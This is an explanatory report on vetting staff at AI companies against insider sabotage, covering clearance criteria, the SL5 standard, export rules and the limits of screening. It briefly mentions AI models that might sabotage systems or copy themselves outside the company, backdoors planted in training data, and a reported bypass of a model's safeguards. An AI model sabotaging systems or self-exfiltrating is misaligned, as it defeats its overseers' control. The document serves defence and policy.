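Existing laws provide most of these powers for arson, bombing and hacking. A new law would add most where police currently have few offences to charge, such as a plot to flood a private data centre. Even there, someone has to discover the plot in time. A colleague may notice that an engineer has become bitter and started asking about backups. She can't easily call the police about that, and no judge would grant a warrant on it, but his employer could take away his access the same afternoon.

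## How does personnel vetting work?

Through personnel vetting, an employer decides carefully, and more than once, whether to trust someone with access. The employer can withdraw an engineer's access on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor would need for a conviction, because it only has to decide whether to keep trusting the engineer. The checks should be more thorough for people who could do more harm.

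### Before and after the decision to trust someone

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides protective measures into three groups. "Pre-trust" measures apply before an organisation gives someone access, and "in-trust" measures apply for as long as the person has it. "Foundations" such as governance and workplace culture support both.

Vetting begins with identity because later checks are useless if the records belong to someone else. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get American IT jobs, and some of them ran "laptop farms" to access their employers' systems. Once identity is confirmed, the employer can look for a criminal record and verify past jobs and qualifications, and most commercial checks go no further.

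For more sensitive jobs, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire. The US government's version, the SF-86, includes questions about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records, then interview the applicant and people who know them. They look into finances because a person in debt may be easier to bribe, and into foreign ties because a foreign government may pressure a relative. A lie can matter more than what it hides, because anyone who discovers the secret can use it for blackmail.

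An official or manager then compares the findings with written criteria and decides whether to grant access. Vetting has to continue after this decision because most known insiders developed harmful intentions only after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer. Michael Thomas, for example, sabotaged his employer after it fired his friend, which no check on his first day could have predicted.

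Governments have often left long gaps between checks. Paul Martin's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (RUSI, 2025) notes that Britain need not formally review an ordinary Security Clearance for ten years, or its highest level, Developed Vetting, for seven. The United States is moving away from periodic reviews. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets defence contractors' staff, announced in *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* that it would stop periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractors, though they must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. It relies instead on continuous vetting, in which computers search for new arrests, debts and other warning signs.

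Computer monitoring misses a lot of what happens away from a keyboard. Martin thinks colleagues and managers are often the best placed to notice a problem, and sometimes the only people who can, but they need to know what to report and trust the person they report it to. Martin also suggests a working group that brings departments together, because the evidence may be scattered among them. For example, human resources might know about a grievance and the security team about a large download at midnight, and neither looks worrying alone.

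The last step is to remove access, which employers should do when people change roles as well as when they leave. Otherwise staff accumulate permissions they no longer need, which security specialists call privilege creep. Closing an account isn't always enough, and it would set off a kill switch like Davis Lu's. Before dismissing an engineer with similar access, an AI company should search for programs the engineer has left running.

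### Weighing a person's history

The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4, set the criteria for American security clearances and replaced all earlier national criteria. They also apply to "sensitive positions", whose holders could seriously harm national security even if they never see a classified document. That makes them relevant to sabotage, since an engineer can wreck a system without seeing classified information.

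SEAD-4 has 13 guidelines, on subjects including foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the use of information technology. Each lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could reduce the concern. The official deciding the case, called an adjudicator, considers the "whole person" rather than using a points system. This includes how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again.

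Suppose an engineer has a brother in a country known to recruit Americans as spies. Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, the brother is a concern if he creates a heightened risk that somebody could pressure or manipulate her. The risk is small if he is a dentist she calls twice a year, and much greater if he works for the country's security ministry. Deep ties to the United States count in her favour if they make it likely she would put its interests first.

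The debt falls under Guideline F, which covers financial considerations. An adjudicator would worry less if the debt came from a medical emergency and she was steadily paying it off than if she had gambled the money away and had no plan to repay it.

If she reported both facts and the circumstances were favorable, she might well get her clearance. Hiding her brother could itself disqualify her if she was required to disclose that foreign association. An adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning, or grant an exception if safeguards can control a specific risk.

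An adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt about an applicant in favour of national security, whereas a jury with a reasonable doubt about a defendant must acquit. The vetting rule makes sense if refusing a trustworthy engineer does much less harm than admitting a saboteur, but it will exclude some people who would never have done anything wrong.

An AI company couldn't adopt all of SEAD-4 unchanged. Guideline A concerns allegiance to the United States and treats support for sabotage or terrorism against the country as a warning sign, but an engineer who thinks his employer's model will kill everyone may still be loyal to the country. It also wouldn't be sensible to reject everyone who fears AI, since the company's own chief executive may share the fear. The company would do better to ask about conduct, such as whether an applicant has ever damaged an employer's systems or helped plan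 an attack. An applicant who had ruined a colleague's training run, as Tian did, would have to explain it, and an adjudicator could reasonably give less weight to a single incident from ten years ago, when the applicant was a student.

### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

The operator of an American nuclear power plant must have high assurance that anyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable, and isn't an unreasonable risk to the public. The rule, section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, explicitly includes the potential to commit radiological sabotage in that risk. Operators must verify the person's identity, examine their employment, credit and criminal history, ask others about their character and arrange a psychological assessment.

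Once someone has access, colleagues trained to notice troubling behaviour must report it, and workers must report their own arrests. The operator normally repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, but every three years for some workers, including the administrators of the plant's important computer networks and the people who decide who gets access. AI companies could usefully recheck people in both roles more often too. A network administrator may be able to do more damage than someone standing next to the reactor, and a corrupt vetting officer could let in many saboteurs.

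These rules apply to commercial plants. In 2017, the Department of Energy adopted the SEAD-4 criteria for access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium.

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens follow a stricter eligibility rule. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Under section 73.10 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may have access to one without federal approval, which follows an FBI check and lasts at most three years. Automatic bars to approval include a conviction for any crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, and, for anyone who is not a permanent US resident, citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. An adjudicator using SEAD-4 could forgive a 30-year-old conviction, but the laboratory rule does not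 allow that.

The FBI check mostly looks for a set list of disqualifying facts, so it could miss someone with a clean record who had become dangerously unstable. For the most dangerous biological agents, the laboratory must therefore assess each person's suitability itself before giving them access, and keep doing so afterwards, with staff reporting concerns about themselves and each other.

The pathogen rule also defines access sensibly, covering anyone who can gain possession of the agent as well as those who handle it. An AI company that applied this definition to its models would have to vet a cloud administrator who could copy or delete the weights, even if her job never required her to open the file.

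### From RAND's report to the SL5 standard

The best-known security proposals for AI companies come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one before. On personnel, it recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes to detect insider threats.

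RAND's report is mainly about theft, so it leaves out much of what a saboteur might do, such as corrupting training data. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's later proposal for a national programme, also covers malicious modification and sabotage, and lists personnel security among its main needs.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for the highest security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. Their goal is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to withstand states' highest-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion. The standard sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the most important models and security systems.

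All staff would complete a "Private SF-86", which resembles the US government's questionnaire but relies on records that a private company can lawfully check. For the two highest levels, the company would also interview the applicant and their references. Staff at level three would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at level four would also have to report travel plans, and those at level five would face restrictions after leaving the company. The company would repeat its screening every 13 months at the highest level and every 18 months at the lowest, which is still more often than Britain rescreens officials with Developed Vetting.

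The SL5 standard supplements RAND's report. It takes its name from the report's fifth level and adds detailed requirements for that level alone, so RAND's descriptions of the lower levels still apply. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that take a long time to prepare.

One of its rules looks very hard to follow. Every place where staff connect to the protected network must be inside a secure area called a Red Zone, which only people at level five may enter without an escort. Researchers at levels three and four would need a level-five colleague with them all day. A company would have to hire many escorts or put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting, and the second option would weaken the principle that checks should match the job.

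Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has inherent limits and may not be good enough against a foreign intelligence service. A company can ask an applicant about foreign contacts, but it can't search classified files to check whether he left one out. So they think companies may need government help.

### Four jobs at an AI company

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a less demanding system that, for most employees, involves little more than checking their immigration status and searching official lists of restricted people. The US government similarly grades its national security positions by how much damage their holders could cause. Four invented employees show how an AI company might grade its positions this way.

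The first is a recruiter with a building pass and an email account but no access to any model. She could still let an intruder through a door or leak personal data. Checks on her identity, right to work, job history and any relevant criminal record seem enough. I think the SL5 standard goes too far in asking her for a Private SF-86, because a file of every employee's debts and foreign relatives would be worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

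A researcher who questions unreleased models can't change them, but could extract dangerous information, such as help with a weapon, or learn about weaknesses that an attacker could use. Just Security recommends a closer look at such researchers' "substantive contacts", an idea from US arms-export rules. The company would ask about regular travel to certain countries, business interests there and continuing contact with their governments' agents. Under the arms-export rules, nationality alone doesn't disqualify someone. The company should also record the researcher's questions and the model's answers, because a model can generate sensitive information that never existed as a file.

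Engineers who can change training data should get nearly the same scrutiny as people who handle model weights, including the full questionnaire, interviews and a review of their finances and foreign ties. Such an engineer could plant a backdoor that survives into every copy of the finished model, and nobody might notice for a year. The Just Security article reserves the strictest checks for people who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, and doesn't specify a level of vetting for these engineers. That omission is understandable because the article is about keeping technology from foreign governments.

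An administrator who can alter or delete a model's weights could destroy the company's main asset in an afternoon or replace it with a poisoned version. Before granting this access, the company should vet the administrator against criteria adapted from SEAD-4, the US government's guidelines for granting security clearances. It should then continue the checks for as long as the administrator has access.

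| Job | Worst likely sabotage | Checks before access | While access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Lets an intruder in | Identity, right to work, job history, relevant criminal record, official lists | New checks if she changes job |
| Researcher who queries unreleased models | Passes on weaknesses to an attacker | The same, plus travel, foreign contacts and business ties | Logs of questions and answers, and periodic rescreening |
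| Engineer who changes training data | Plants a lasting backdoor | The same, plus questionnaire, interviews and finances | Second person reviews changes, and the company keeps old versions |
| Administrator of weights | Deletes or replaces the model | The same, plus a formal decision on SEAD-4 lines | Continuous vetting, and two people approve each operation |

The company would have to decide how thoroughly to vet people within the limits of employment and privacy law. Instead of vetting someone more heavily, it could limit the damage they could do in the job, for example by keeping a backup that the administrator can't reach.

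AI agents may do some of these jobs, and they have no passport or former employer to check. Martin and Mercer suggest that companies test a system's honesty and reliability before giving it access, then monitor what it does. They also warn that new training data can change a system's behaviour, so companies should probably test it again after each upgrade.

### Why vetting isn't enough on its own

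Interviews cannot show what someone will do in two years, so companies normally combine vetting with narrow access, logs and a two-person rule. These measures limit what an employee can do if the vetting was wrong.

Narrow access means each person can reach only what their job requires. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate the systems that hold the most sensitive weights and let them run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed, so an administrator couldn't simply log in and type a destructive command. Logging may deter some people, but the logs should go to a system the administrator doesn't control, because Thomas interfered with his company's alerts.

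A hypothetical example shows how much a two-person rule could add to vetting. Suppose 20 administrators can delete a model, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur. If one person can act alone, the chance that the group contains a saboteur is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If any two must act together, the group must contain at least two saboteurs for sabotage to succeed. There are 190 possible pairs, each with a one in a million chance of being two saboteurs, so the overall chance is roughly 190 in a million, or 0.019%.

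| | One person can act alone | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 administrators, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 2.0% | 0.019% |
| Better vetting halves each person's chance | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| Only five administrators, without better vetting | 0.5% | 0.001% |

Vetting and the two-person rule strengthen each other. Halving each administrator's chance of being a saboteur halves the danger when one can act alone, but cuts it to a quarter when two must agree. Reducing the number of administrators, as RAND recommends, helps even more in this example, and it costs less than background checks that include interviews with former neighbours.

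The real benefit would be smaller because the chances wouldn't be independent. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited one administrator might also recruit his friend. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating people's duties to make such collusion harder. They add that at least one of the two people approving any operation on the weights should be at the highest sensitivity level, and that cryptography should enforce the rule so that neither person has the whole key.

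A lone saboteur might also fool an honest colleague. This is difficult if he wants to delete a model, because the colleague can see what she is approving. It is much easier if he wants to add faulty training examples that look like honest mistakes. The two-person rule therefore works only if the second person understands the change and has time to examine it.

Stopping a dangerous model shouldn't require two people's approval. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. An engineer who sees an AI agent endangering a water plant should be able to pause it alone, though the company could still require a second person's approval to delete the model's weights.

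## What do governments and AI companies require of staff today?

No general federal law requires American AI companies to check whether an engineer is trustworthy. A company can usually let someone edit its training data after checking little more than their right to work. Staff who handle classified material do need a security clearance, and export rules limit what some foreign employees may see. Most other vetting at AI companies is voluntary, and employment law forbids some kinds of it.

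### The American offer of help

President Trump offered AI companies help with vetting staff in early June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum instructs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments on using AI for national security. It gave several of them 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The government could then help companies vet staff and secure data centres, and share intelligence about threats with them.

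Agencies can search classified files that companies can't. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the company a recommendation about access. The memorandum doesn't require companies to accept this help or entitle them to it, and Congress would still have to fund it.

The 120 days ended in early October. By December the government didn't seem to have announced which companies could get vetting help, which jobs it would cover, or what an engineer could do if an agency advised against him. Some of the details may be secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

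The memorandum is stricter about AI that the government itself uses. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This turns the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic into a policy for every supplier. A contract can forbid hidden updates, but the supplier's engineers may still be able to send them. To meet the rule fully, an agency would have to run the model on machines the supplier can't reach, or approve every change itself.

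### Reporting duties and bills

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders. Developers can choose their methods, so one could rely on access controls and do little vetting. Congress's defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI suppliers that covers insider threats, among other risks.

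A newer bill would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on their vetting. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The bill covers companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

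These suppliers would have to describe their personnel vetting, insider-threat measures and access controls with each bid, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected incidents, including sabotage, that materially affected the security of their models. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute national security risk.

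The bill wouldn't require companies to vet anyone. A supplier could comply by truthfully reporting weak checks, although the Pentagon might then choose a competitor. The duty to report incidents seems more useful, because a large supplier that caught an engineer corrupting a dataset might no longer be able to fire the engineer without reporting the incident.

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI safety laws, but calls the laws' scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. These controls would restrict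 who can buy AI chips but wouldn't affect who can work on a model.

The accord that technology executives signed with Trump in September doesn't fill the gap either. According to AP, it is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits.

### Why showing someone a file can be an export

Export rules impose compulsory limits on staff based on citizenship and immigration status, not conduct. The Export Administration Regulations control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a "deemed export".

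A California company needs a licence to send a controlled chip design to China, so it also needs one before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can open the file. The application covers only that engineer and includes her résumé, and she can't do the work while officials consider it. The company may not need a licence for a French colleague, because exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries. It doesn't need one for a Chinese engineer with a green card, because the regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

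Companies manage these differences through a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security lists the six elements the Commerce Department looks for: commitment from management, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A chip company's plan might require it to keep the design on a separate server, list the people who can open it and record each time they do. An AI company's plan would also have to cover its logs of questions and answers.

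Separate rules on weapons technology are stricter. The US government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals under those rules, and an AI company can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain weapons technology. The company might therefore have to keep Chinese nationals away from tests that try to draw weapons information out of the model, while letting them work on almost everything else.

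The export rules protect secrets, though a control plan may also reduce the risk of sabotage by limiting who can reach a system. The rules don't restrict an American engineer with a grievance, and they may not restrict a foreign administrator who can delete a file of weights but never sees its contents.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed without warning from companies' long-held assumption that letting a foreigner use software over the internet wasn't an export unless they also handed over the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces this assumption to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

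On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

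Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

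Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he acted because military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might get hold of the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

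Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A Texas address doesn't show whether a customer is Canadian, and blocking foreign internet connections would have missed Canadians in Texas while cutting off Americans abroad.

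Axios reports that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. The order covered them even though the government's complaint was about safeguards, not their conduct. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, the order would have let an American keep using Amazon's technique but stopped a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using the model to help fix the problem.

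Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the technique exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

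Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as approved organisations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 organisations were approved, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The table shows how the rules applied to four invented Anthropic employees.

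| Employee | Ordinary controlled technology | Both models, from 12 June | Mythos 5, from 26 June | Fable 5, 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Permanent resident from Saudi Arabia | No licence | Probably no licence | No licence | Probably no licence |
| French citizen on a work visa | Licence for some technology | Licence | No licence | Licence |
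| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Licence, with fewer exceptions | Licence | No licence | Licence |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version meant for the public. The order also treated French and Chinese employees the same, although the ordinary rules distinguish between them. Neither result makes much sense if the aim was to keep dangerous people from using a dangerous model.

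On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised to give the government early access to its most powerful future models and to assign staff to work with the government's testers.

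The order's legal basis remains doubtful. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to one as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick has withdrawn it, so a court may never decide whether it was legal.

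According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a model a question and receives an answer. Until that is settled, every AI company with foreign staff has to plan for another such letter. The title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) is a fair description of the situation, especially since Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms when he first relaxed them. A company could at least record which employees are foreign persons and which models they need, so it could apply for licences quickly.

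### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models, and the buildings and machines that house them, with adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't require them to vet staff. Providers can show compliance by, for example, following a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which covers staff in more detail.

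Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to guard against insiders, including AI models that might sabotage systems or copy themselves outside the company. One measure is a background check on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights or might reasonably gain that access, and on people who can access the systems that control such access. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same aim.

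The code's wording clearly covers an administrator of the model weights, but it may not cover an engineer who edits training data without access to the weights, even though that engineer could plant a backdoor just as well. The code also lets companies decide how thorough a check should be, so one company might interview former colleagues while another only looks for a criminal record.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement and would need to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

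### What AI companies do themselves

AI companies seem to publish more about their technical controls than about whom they vet or why they would reject someone. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, for example, it announced that two people would have to authorise access to model weights. Its security standard at the time didn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

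Job advertisements give some idea of what has changed since then. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* found OpenAI advertising for a security investigator with counter-intelligence skills and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Revelio Labs, which studies hiring, told the newspaper that counter-intelligence jobs were new at leading AI companies. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

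The companies have also recruited more senior people from American intelligence. A former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the security company Strider, who thinks states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers should know how a foreign service approaches an employee, but hiring them doesn't show how a company vets its other staff.

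A recent case at OpenAI shows why checks on staff matter after hiring too. Prosecutors allege that in September 2026 an engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI dismissed him, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications.

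Recording a meeting is spying rather than sabotage, but the same weaknesses could help a saboteur. If the allegations are true, a rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts, like the one in the SL5 standard, might have given OpenAI an earlier warning, but only if the accused person had obeyed it. Former employees told reporters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Narrower access would have limited what any one person could learn from the code, however carefully the company had vetted them.

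OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. According to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. But Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. If he is right, a company that loses a month to thorough vetting may fall behind one that vets less, which is an argument for making some checks compulsory for every company at the same time.

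### What employers may not do

Most leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background investigations by outside firms. The employer must tell the applicant in writing what the investigation will cover and get written permission. The applicant can ask for a copy of the report.

Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He argued that job candidates shouldn't see counter-intelligence assessments about them, so the law's disclosure requirement can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. For example, if an informant tells an investigator that an applicant's cousin works for a foreign spy agency, showing the applicant the report could expose the informant and warn the agency.

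The right to a copy also protects innocent applicants, because an applicant may be the only person who can spot that the investigator has confused her with a stranger of the same name. Just Security proposes that Congress override the California law, and similar laws elsewhere, only for certain sensitive AI jobs and only where their procedures get in the way. I think that is reasonable if the applicant still gets a summary of the reasons and a chance to reply to someone independent. Otherwise, a false report could keep her out of every leading AI company without her knowing why.

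Discrimination law limits how far an employer can rely on nationality. American employers can't reject someone because of national origin. They generally can't prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees either, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules don't give employers a general exemption from these limits. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports.

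An AI company can therefore keep a Chinese engineer on a work visa away from controlled technology until it has a licence, but it can't cite the trouble of getting a licence as a reason not to hire a Chinese-born permanent resident, because it doesn't need one for her.

California law also limits how employers can vet people for criminal records and politics. Employers must generally make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions, and must then consider how the offence relates to the job. The state also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so a company that refused to hire anyone who had marched for a pause in AI development could be breaking the law.

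Under European privacy law, a private employer can process someone's criminal record only if EU or national law allows it, so a company that follows the Code of Practice may be able to run a fuller check in one country than in another. The company would also need a strong legal reason to record an employee's political opinions.

### Should foreigners be kept out?

Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, thinks foreign nationals at AI companies need more scrutiny. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, she argues that a spy can gain valuable information without stealing a whole model, just by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. Her case is stronger for employees whose governments can threaten their relatives at home.

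But nationality is a poor guide to who poses a risk. The accused OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, so the deemed-export rule wouldn't have restricted him. The sabotage cases also had little to do with foreign loyalties, since Michael Thomas and Tian Keyu both acted over grievances at work.

American companies would also lose many of their best researchers if they excluded foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. This figure overstates how many people a ban would affect, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. The AI companies don't publish their own figures.

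Even a ban limited to Chinese nationals could exclude many AI researchers. A study of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, found that 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That figure seems high, given how much AI research Chinese universities and companies publish, and may describe a narrower group. Not everyone who studied in China is a Chinese citizen, but the figures leave little doubt that American AI depends heavily on people from China.

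An American ban could send those researchers, and whatever they remember about American models, to China, the country it was meant to guard against. The Chinese government recruits scientists through programmes such as Qiming, and has also approached leading researchers with no ties to China.

Just Security favors judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. A Chinese engineer who visits her parents and has no dealings with the state might get access after a closer review, while an American who kept meeting a foreign recruiter in secret might lose it. Such reviews take longer than checking a passport, and investigators can misjudge people. But the reviews would catch some citizens whom a ban based on nationality would miss, and let a company keep many of the foreign engineers who know its models well enough to notice tampering.

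According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, administration officials had discussed a broader ban that would have barred foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept it out of the June executive order.

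## How well does vetting prevent sabotage?

Saboteurs are so rare that even if a company's review of people's contacts and conduct is fairly accurate, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

### Looking for three people among 3,000

Suppose an AI company employs 3,000 people, three of whom will one day sabotage a model. Its screening flags 80% of future saboteurs and 5% of everyone else. On average, it flags 2.4 saboteurs and about 150 innocent people, so each flagged person has only a 1.6% chance of being a saboteur. There is also a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that the screening misses at least one of the three.

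If the company dismissed everyone on the list, it would lose 5% of its honest staff and might still employ a saboteur. It would be more sensible to treat a flag as a reason for a second check. If that check were equally accurate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would cut the list to about nine people, two of them saboteurs. Being on the shorter list would still be far too weak a reason to dismiss someone, but an investigator could interview nine people properly while their managers suspended their most sensitive access. However, a second check would also clear some real saboteurs, so on average one of the three would now escape.

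The two checks might well produce the same errors. If an engineer's debts put her on the list and the second investigator reads the same credit report, she will probably fail again.

Screening fewer people would not by itself make each flag more reliable. Suppose the company checks only the 300 people who can change models or training data, and saboteurs are no more common among them than among other staff. It would flag 15 innocent people instead of 150, but each person it flagged would still have a 1.6% chance of being a saboteur. That chance rises only if the company starts with some evidence. In the last row of the table, colleagues have already reported 100 people for worrying conduct, including two of the three saboteurs.

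| Group the company screens | Saboteurs flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | 2.4 | 150 | 1.6% |
| All 3,000, then a second check of those flagged | 1.9 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 300 staff with sensitive access | 0.24 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 100 staff whom colleagues have reported | 1.6 | 4.9 | 25% |

An 80% detection rate is also optimistic. Most known insiders turned against their employers only after joining, so there may be nothing to find when they are vetted.

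### What lie detectors can and can't do

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation for the US Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to look for spies and saboteurs at its laboratories. A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The council imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the research justified.

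If examiners tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people would fail and only eight of them would be spies. About 200 loyal employees would come under suspicion for each spy caught. If examiners set the test to fail very few loyal employees, only 41 people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. This lenient setting would classify over 99.5% of people correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that examiners would get right by passing everyone without a test.

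Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. The 57 studies the council relied on all used questions about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A question about whether someone took a file home yesterday has a clear answer, but screening questions are vaguer. An engineer who once ruined a training run by accident might react strongly if asked whether she had ever damaged her employer's systems. The council also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may respond as liars are expected to. This would be a serious problem if Chinese-born engineers already feel that their employers suspect them.

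Trained spies may be able to control their responses. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

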